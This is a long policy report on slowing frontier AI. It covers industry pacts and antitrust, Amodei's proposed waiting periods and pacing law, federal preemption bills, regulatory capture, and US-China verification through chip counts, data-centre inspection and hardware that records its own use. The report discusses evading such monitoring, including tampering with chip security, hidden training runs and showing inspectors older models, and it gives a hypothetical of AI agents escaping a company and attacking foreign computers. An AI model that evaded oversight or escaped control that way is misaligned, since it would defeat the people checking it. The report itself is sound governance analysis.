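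The strength of the objection depends on the agreement. If every developer accepts the same delay, all their customers wait and the leaders stay ahead. Staying ahead makes the delay acceptable to the leaders, but it is also what should worry a competition authority. A fixed limit on capability instead lets trailing developers catch up. Meta was about 3.6 months behind the leader on Epoch AI's index in May 2026, so if it kept the same pace, it would catch up while the leader was halted at the limit for four months. An agreement that requires expensive compliance work burdens small companies most.

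An agreement would be easier to defend if it applied only to the most capable models, left companies free to compete on price and products, and ended on a set date unless they renewed it with evidence that it was still needed. Even then, customers would wait longer for better models, and developers might benefit from saving the cost of a training run. Whether the delay is justified depends on how dangerous the next models are, which a competition court is poorly equipped to judge.

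OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any single lab, company or interest group. Amodei also says society must have a say. Critics such as Karpf can reasonably ask why, in that case, the developers are drafting the limits. One answer is that they know the technology best and governments have been slow. Another is that developers already set the pace, without anyone's consent, whenever they start a training run. These are reasons for developers to propose a limit and publish their evidence, but they don't give developers the right to make the final decision.

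American law already has one way to combine the two roles. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first consult the chair of the FTC and find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A slowdown would be an unusual use of this power, and Ferguson's remarks suggest how he would advise the attorney general.

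## National law that binds every frontier developer

A national law applies to every developer in the country, whether or not it would have signed a pact. It also largely avoids the competition-law problem, because developers that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other. American courts also generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would limit competition. A government can also fine a developer or block its model.

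Congress could make a foreign developer such as Moonshot meet American rules before it sells in the United States, but it couldn't stop the company from training models in China. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary hostile to Anthropic, concludes that a slowdown is impossible, citing an index on which a Moonshot model from November scores 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most measures, however, put the gap at about half a year, which leaves the United States some room to slow down.

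David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, asks why developers need a law at all. In September he told Anthropic's Amodei and OpenAI's Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, arguing that their two companies set the frontier (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). He thinks they also have a commercial reason to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could expose them to huge liability claims. But Anthropic and OpenAI may not be the only companies at the frontier. Google's best model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index in May, so Google could overtake both companies if they alone slowed down.

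### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law with five parts, which Hot Air summarises in most detail:

1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not only before release. They would disclose serious incidents to the public and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block a release or a training run.
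3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would have to admit them. They could come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
4. A speed limit. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. Pacing. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and would block models that crossed a threshold without them.

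The testing rule would let the government stop a model that it found too dangerous. The pacing rule goes further, because the government could stop a model for missing safeguards alone, even if no harm was imminent. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, thinks the two rules together come close to a licence to train, and that this is the most far-reaching idea in the essay. In September, Amodei also considered a cap on the computing power used for capability research. He now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer, whereas a cap would only slow them down.

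Amodei wants these rules to add to existing liability law. InfoCom reports that people could still sue a company that had met every requirement.

### What an audit can establish

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and tests but doubts they would constrain developers. The main developers already test their models before release, so requiring tests would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He asks who would audit the reports and who would decide whether they were good enough.

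An agency with the power to block a model still needs evidence before it can use that power. Anthropic found that its own tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. An ambiguous result would let a model through if the government has to prove that it is dangerous, but would stop it if the developer has to prove that it is safe. If the law doesn't say who has the burden of proof, each attempt to block a model would probably end up in court.

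Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further. They argue that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so judging models case by case could give risky development "a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams (2026). This is a serious objection to any official finding that a model is safe, but a weaker one to audits of what a company has done. An inspector with access to the records can establish whether staff ran the promised tests, who could copy the weights, and which research projects used a new model.

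Much then depends on the auditor's access and what it may publish. Tech Trenches points out that when METR reported in November on its months inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The waiting period, step by step

Anthropic's own waiting period starts when the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. For the next 14 days, staff may not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. They may use it for alignment, security and safety work, and the rule allows capability research with older models. The restriction then ends whether or not the model has passed a test.

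The legal version would apply to every frontier developer and initially last 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's own period. An agency could later extend it substantially. It would probably have narrow exceptions for the same kinds of safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own period. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

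The exemption is the hardest part to enforce. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment work, but it also makes the model more useful for research. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay lets an evaluator judge which work is exempt, but doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of what the new model did. Nobody could check from outside because, as Sinha remarks in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a data centre training a model's successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes.

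A law would also have to cover rivals. Otherwise, if a developer released its model during the waiting period, a competitor could pay for access and use the model for capability research before the developer was allowed to.

Suppose a leading developer finishes a model on 1 January and its rival finishes an equally good one on 1 April. Each then needs six months of research, using its new model, to finish the next one. For simplicity, we count 60 days as two months and 90 days as three, and we assume that capability research stops completely during the wait.

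| | Leader's next model | Rival's next model | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 1 July | 1 October | 3 months |
| Only the leader waits 14 days | 15 July | 1 October | 2½ months |
| Only the leader waits 60 days | 1 September | 1 October | 1 month |
| Both wait 60 days | 1 September | 1 December | 3 months |
| Both wait 90 days | 1 October | 1 January | 3 months |

The rule restricts research, not sales, so neither developer has to delay selling its first model. Customers get the next model two or three months later. If a developer with a three-month lead waited 60 days by itself, it would lose two-thirds of that lead in one generation and fall behind in the next. If it waited only 14 days, the lead would last about six generations, which may be why Anthropic is willing to try 14 days alone but wants a law for anything longer.

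If staff carried on with older models at half the speed, they would still do a month's work during a 60-day wait, and the next model would be one month late instead of two.

If every developer has to wait equally long, the leader stays the same number of months ahead, but its lead in capability can shrink. In the earlier example of accelerating development, the fourth generation took 1.8 months, so a three-month lead would be more than one generation. A two-month wait lengthens that generation to 3.8 months, which makes the same lead less than one generation. The leader is therefore less likely to get so far ahead that others can't catch up. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic wants the rule only to stay ahead.

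Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI objects that Amodei's waiting periods would still let AI progress speed up dramatically. The same example supports his objection, since its cycles still shrink from eight months to almost two. The wait only sets a minimum cycle length, so a government that wanted no more than two generations a year would need a six-month wait.

### Licences, bans and regulatory markets

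Under a licensing system, a developer can't begin training until an agency approves, whereas under a power to block, it can begin unless the agency objects. The difference matters most when the agency is short of staff, because licensing then delays models that may be harmless, while a power to block lets through models that nobody has examined.

Sacks criticises approval before release as a "DMV for AI", after the American driving-licence offices notorious for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his warning that aircraft and medicine regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win in the meantime.

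A queue could also change developers' relative positions, which a uniform wait does not. Suppose an agency reviews one model at a time and takes four months for each. A leader that applies on 1 January gets its answer on 1 May. A rival that applies on 1 April waits until the agency is free and gets its answer on 1 September, so the leader's three-month advantage becomes four. Hiring more staff or requiring the agency to decide within a fixed time would solve this.

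The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place. The ban would remove the incentive that makes American companies race, at least if the government could tell when a model was about to cross that threshold. That is difficult because models already outperform people at some tasks while failing at easier ones. The pause might also last a long time if Congress and the president couldn't agree on the rules that would end it.

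Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban self-improving AI and hold developers civilly and criminally liable if their models break the law, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). A ban on a research method is easier to define than a ban on a level of intelligence. But Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so lawmakers would have to define how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

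The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has a much milder proposal. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government specify when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Past that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggest using competition to improve regulation. A government would set targets, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and license private regulators to meet them. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that missed the targets. Private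 regulators could pay engineers more and update their methods faster than a government agency can.

Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator, as banks could choose which agency rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Anthropic's policy framework tries to prevent this "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But if developers can't choose, regulators have less reason to compete on price.

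Regulatory markets also depend on measurable results, which works for common accidents but poorly for catastrophes. If the target is a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and a careless regulator allows 1 in 100, there is still a 90% chance that nothing will go wrong in ten years. If nothing does, the careless regulator will look as good as the others and probably charge less.

### A federal minimum or a federal ceiling

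Federal lawmakers also have to decide how far federal law should preempt, or displace, state law on the same matter. A federal minimum, or floor, overrides weaker state rules but leaves stricter ones in force, while a ceiling prevents states from setting stricter rules.

Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and required no audits. If the federal law were a floor, developers would still have to report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and pay for the Illinois audit. If it were a ceiling, they would follow only the federal rule, and people in those states would lose the faster reports and the audit.

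A federal floor therefore closes gaps without ending duplicated work, while a ceiling ends the duplication but weakens protection in states that had required more. How far a careful developer falls behind its American rivals depends on how much the federal law requires of everyone. A compulsory 60-day wait would protect that developer from them equally well as a floor or a ceiling, but it wouldn't help against a Chinese competitor such as Moonshot.

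The technology industry mostly wants a single rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. More than 90% of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

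Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* argues that the patchwork of state AI laws is a smaller problem than the industry claims. Of the 1,136 AI bills that state lawmakers proposed in 2025, 136 became law, and only 26 of those regulated private companies' use or development of AI.

At a debate on 1 December, the association's head, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of conflicting rules. He complained that some laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). These requirements do conflict, but they concern online safety, not frontier AI.

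Proposals to preempt state AI laws have so far offered little in return. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Zvi's *The Federal AI Policy Framework* called it largely an attempt to kill the California and New York laws without replacing them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says OpenAI's federal proposal specifies preemption far more fully than the thresholds, measurements and assessors that the rest of the plan needs.

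Anthropic's position is less clear. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states* reported that Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in June 2025 because it would have stopped states from acting while there was no national policy to fall back on. In his November essay, he calls for a floor. But in October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

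Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that preemption should be narrow and that the company would revise the wording. In a statement Zvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he added that some members of Congress won't support a safety law unless it also limits regulation. That fairly describes the bargaining in October, when Republicans controlled both houses, but the November midterms changed the balance.

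### Federal bills in December 2026

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

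On 19 November, Trahan proposed turning that clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are more protective. The answer won't always be obvious, because a state might demand faster reports than the federal law but define an incident more narrowly.

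The change matters to states that haven't yet passed a law. Utah representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, plans to reintroduce a bill that would make developers publish safety protocols and report incidents. The original clause would probably have blocked much of that bill. Fiefia said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's speed limit has no bill text, sponsor or committee. Its chances depend on the new Congress, in which Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need and the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress.

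Some members of both parties support mandatory risk management for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. Disclosure and audit requirements seem more likely to pass than a power to stop training, because lawmakers in both parties have already written bills that include them.

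### Regulatory capture and the computing threshold

Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome. Sacks has accused Anthropic of it since October 2025, when he said the company was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He argues that tests, evaluators and paperwork cost about the same for any company, so a large developer can afford them more easily than a small one.

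The dispute now centres on how much training compute makes a model a frontier model. Anthropic's draft bill would count models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws is 10²⁶. Leading models now use about 10²⁷, or 100 times Anthropic's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, though he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

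Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's published framework covers only companies that exceed the 10²⁵ threshold and also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on research. A start-up with $20 million in revenue and a small research budget could therefore train a model well above the threshold and still be exempt.

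The financial test resolves most of the objection about start-ups, if the final bill includes it. Sacks is still right that a fixed computing threshold, even one of 10²⁶, covers more models every year. Anthropic's framework would require yearly reviews of its thresholds. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal from October 2025, avoids the problem by defining frontier developers by their yearly spending on AI research. This test protects small companies, but it would miss a cheap model distilled from an expensive one.

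Commentators also argue about whether Anthropic is sincere. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Amodei and Clark believe in the dangers they describe. That answers the accusation that they invented them, but a sincere company can still write rules that favour itself, so it is more useful to ask who gains from each rule. As in a private agreement, a capability threshold helps trailing developers, while compulsory evaluators favour large ones.

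The draft bill also drew criticism for being too weak. Only the Department of Commerce could have acted against a model, by asking a federal judge to halt it over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted in Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He acknowledged that Anthropic might reasonably fear how a hostile president would use such powers.

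Sacks thinks the draft covers too many companies, and its other critics think it gives the government too little power over any of them. Both could be right, in which case smaller companies would pay for compliance while the government struggled to stop the most dangerous models. By 30 November, Bullock had become much more critical. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong laws whatever Amodei, its chief executive, wrote. As a test, he proposed that somebody write the bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

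## Agreements between states and how they could be checked

An American law could stop OpenAI and Google from gaining on each other by skipping precautions. But the American industry as a whole would then be in Anthropic's current position, slowing down while rivals not covered by the law carry on, and the race between developers would become a race between governments. Governments that count harm to the public may be in an assurance game even where companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, each government most needs a way to verify that the other is keeping the agreement.

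How much the United States needs China's cooperation depends on how long the safety work will take. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown might be enough. But Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would require well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes that process as extremely complex arms control.

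### What the two countries would have to settle

The United States and China would first have to decide which work the agreement covers. If it covered only public releases, developers could keep building models for internal use. If it covered only companies, armies and intelligence agencies could still train their own models. It would also have to cover data centres that American and Chinese companies own or rent in other countries, or developers could move the forbidden work abroad. Each side would also need to know what it may do if it catches the other cheating.

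The harder question is which country ends up ahead. As with companies, an equal delay would preserve the leader's advantage, while a common ceiling on capability would let the other side catch up, so the United States would prefer the delay and China the ceiling. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal.

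Amodei and Lifland disagree about what should come before negotiations. Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" (quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*) and negotiate limits from that position. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

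A pause might well be a more convincing signal than an essay, but Lifland's plan depends on much faster diplomacy than the United States and the Soviet Union managed when they negotiated their first limits on long-range missiles. Those talks took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. If the United States stopped completely and China didn't, the American lead would run out in about half a year.

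### The four levels of coordination

Amodei's September essay proposes starting with narrow agreements and moving to more ambitious ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the measures, which form four levels. The table lists what each government would need to observe about the other.

| Agreement | What each side would need to observe | Whether it can do so now |
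|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI help with biological weapons | Whether models refuse to help, and whether state laboratories use AI to make weapons | Yes for public models, no for secret laboratories |
| Testing before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks | Whether the tests took place, and on the same model that the developer released | Partly, if the developer cooperates |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | How much AI contributes to its successors, or how fast capability is rising | No |
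| Full pause | Whether anyone is training a frontier model anywhere | Partly for large sites, poorly for small or hidden ones |

Anyone can check whether a public chatbot will help with biological weapons by asking it, although people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. State programmes are much harder to observe. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. A ban on AI help with such weapons would have the same weakness. But neither government gains if terrorists can make a pathogen, so both have a reason to comply with the part of the ban that covers public models, even without inspections.

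To check an agreement on testing before release, an inspector could take a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested model's weights, a short string of characters that changes if any weight changes but doesn't reveal the weights. A later inspection of the developer's servers could confirm that customers were getting the model that had passed. This wouldn't cover models the developer used only internally. It also wouldn't show whether the tests were any good, so two governments could agree that a model had been tested and still not know whether it was safe. Britain's AI Security Institute says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

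A more basic problem with the speed limit is that there is no agreed way to measure speed. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can even measure where the frontier is. Governments would have to limit something easier to observe. They could require a waiting period, which would mean checking dates instead of speed, or cap the computing power that developers use for AI research. Lifland prefers a cap. According to his group's model, if a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, AI would take over all AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. Checking compliance with either limit would still depend on records or equipment inside the developer's own buildings.

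A full pause would spare inspectors from judging how fast anyone was going, but they would still have to tell training from ordinary use, since customers would presumably keep using existing models and the data centres would stay on. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers. Anyone who cheated would also gain most during a full pause, when everyone else had stopped. Amodei considers an agreement of this kind unlikely.

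### What earlier treaties could count

On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from a distance. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so a ban on them would have required inspections on the ground. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty left out underground tests, which both countries continued for decades.

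The United States and the Soviet Union later limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Their 1974 treaty set a maximum of 150 kilotons, but they argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it, because estimates from seismic waves were too imprecise. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed to measure some explosions on site. Checking a limit on size requires more precise measurement than checking a ban, so a limit on the pace of AI development would probably be harder to verify than a halt.

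Amodei models that speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellites could count missile silos because they are large, stay in one place and take a long time to build, and both sides promised not to hide them. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. Satellites couldn't see inside a missile, and the United States didn't want to give up its lead in multiple-warhead missiles. Both countries then added warheads to the missiles they were allowed to keep.

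Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built a tool to measure how fast AI improves itself. Measuring that rate is harder than counting missiles. Inspectors would need at least two measurements of capability, taken at known times, and a developer could show them an older model for either one. Capability also has no natural unit, as the disputes about perplexity show. And a developer can speed up by finding a better training method, without a new building or even a new chip.

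Governments could limit only what they can see, as they did in the 1963 test ban treaty. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of new data centres each may build. It concedes that this limit is coarse, but argues that it would still cause a significant delay because recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding large amounts of capacity. A large data centre is at least as visible as a missile silo. However, both countries would have a strong incentive to fit better chips into the permitted buildings or find more efficient training methods, much as a country with a limited number of missiles could add warheads to each one.

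### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Frontier training needs specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. An Nvidia H100, a common chip of recent years, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though it reaches perhaps 40% of that in real training. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time would need only about 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts, which a country could hide in an ordinary commercial building.

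**Chip counts** could begin at the factory, because very few companies make advanced AI chips or the memory that goes into them. Inspectors could record each chip there and track it to its owner. The count would have to be nearly complete. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors could account for 97% of them, the missing 30,000 would be enough for the larger training run.

Governments are far from that level of accuracy. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, but customers would choose whether to install it. Chinese companies also make their own AI chips. A count based on Nvidia's sales would miss these, and the United States could not count them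 without China's help.

Satellite images and building permits can reveal large data centres and give a rough idea of how much power they use. Epoch AI began publishing such estimates in 2025. Inspectors on site could count the chips and examine how they are connected. In most large training runs, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip running a model for customers works with relatively few others. An agreement could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, so that a data centre could run models but not easily train a large one. However, researchers keep getting better at training over slow connections, and such limits would do less to stop reinforcement learning.

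Methods for inspecting a data centre are therefore partly available, but neither the United States nor China lets the other's inspectors into its frontier data centres. Chatham House thinks the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home. Limiting inspections to chips and cables would avoid part of China's objection to outside access, but inspectors could then verify less.

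**Reports of training runs** are the most familiar method. In 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union still has a similar requirement. Two governments could exchange such reports and check them against chip counts. Without reliable counts, each would have to take the other's reports on trust. If a site had 29,000 H100s running for 100 days and its owner reported training that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the report would cover a fifth of what the chips could have done. The owner would have to explain the rest, perhaps with records of customer use.

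### Hardware that records its own use

Chips could produce some of the evidence themselves. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes how this might work:

1. While a chip is in use, it occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and the order in which the model saw it.
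3. Inspectors choose chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
4. The developer shows which run each fingerprint came from, and trusted computers repeat small parts of the run to check that the record is true.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a secret run used 1% of a country's registered chips. If inspectors examined 300 at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one had been used in it. If the run used only 0.1%, they would have to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. Random checks can't catch chips that are missing from the register, so this method also depends on the register being complete.

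In 2025, researchers at RAND and elsewhere described six largely independent ways to check an agreement, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. The researchers concluded that governments could eventually combine these methods into a robust system, but that much of the technology had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

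Existing security features aren't designed to withstand tampering by their owner. In October 2025, university researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of modern processors, which let them defeat the checks meant to verify work on Nvidia's AI chips. A government could afford far more elaborate attacks. Inspectors could use seals, cameras and surprise visits to make tampering riskier, much as nuclear inspectors do.

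The two countries would also have to trust the same hardware. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in a chip it sold there, which Nvidia denied. Neither country is likely to accept a recording device designed in the other. They could design a simple device together, and each could take samples apart to look for hidden functions.

Work on verification is still at an early stage, and no working system exists yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the American government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for verification together.

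### Four designs for an agreement

**A cap on training.** The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published the most detailed draft treaty in November 2025. Lifland calls it Plan S and includes it among the deals he would try to negotiate. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of what training a leading model now takes, and would monitor smaller runs down to 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The limit is this low so that unmonitored chips could not reach the banned level quickly. At the speeds used above, 16 H100s would take about five years.

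A fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now could match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that advances superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban would be easier to enforce against large experiments, which need monitored chips. Critics can fairly object that it means policing ideas and would give governments a reason to watch scientists closely. MIRI accepts that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, give up benefits of AI and end the American lead, but considers racing to superintelligence more dangerous.

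**A conditional treaty** would let developers continue until AI reached an agreed level of risk, then require them to stop. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed one in 2024. Governments that doubt the danger can sign without giving up much, since they don't expect AI to reach that level.

Both sides of a conditional treaty will have strong reasons to dispute the evidence that is meant to trigger a stop. Suppose each country's AI institute has a 70% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless one, and that their judgements are independent. If both institutes must agree before development stops, they will stop 49% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones. If either can trigger a stop, they will stop 91% of dangerous models but also 19% of harmless ones. Supporters can reply that governments could reduce the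 room for argument by agreeing on specific tests beforehand, and could install the monitoring before anyone needs it. That would make a conditional treaty more useful than a promise to negotiate later, even with an imperfect trigger.

**A joint laboratory** would replace the competitors with one institution. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop advanced AI for all its members, while the members banned such work everywhere else. Without rivals, the consortium could test each model for as long as necessary.

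A joint AI project would require the United States and China to share their best methods, and each might suspect the other of taking what it learned to a secret national project. The nearest precedent is a 1946 American proposal for an international authority to control dangerous atomic work. The United States offered to give up its own bombs once controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first, and the plan failed. A more modest option is to start with a joint laboratory for safety research and verification, where sharing results helps both countries. This could succeed without much trust, though it wouldn't stop anyone from racing.

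**An inspection agency** would leave development to companies and countries but check that they followed common rules. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* calls for a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability. An international body would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central role in setting the standards.

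An AI agency would mainly have to inspect the United States and China, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has little power over either. Both are among the five recognised nuclear powers, which accept its inspections only voluntarily and only at civilian sites. Chatham House adds that most international institutions can't enforce rules on such states, and that the United Nations' need for consensus tends to produce the weakest terms everyone can accept.

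The best way for great powers to check an agreement is to inspect each other directly. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Neither country could force the other to comply, but each could have responded if it had found cheating. The United States and China could begin with similar inspections and leave an agency to inspect other countries. If each side prefers to comply as long as the other does, as in an assurance game, it may be enough for inspectors to report what they find.

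### What exists in December 2026

During President Xi's state visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei has welcomed them. The two governments also agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI, and Axios reported that their next exchange was due by November. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had argued against expecting a treaty. It wanted the two sides to compare their worries about losing control of AI and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development.

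An incident channel doesn't limit anything, and it relies on governments to report their own failures. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, for instance, Beijing might reasonably think the attack was deliberate unless someone quickly explained. The Cold War precedent is encouraging, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

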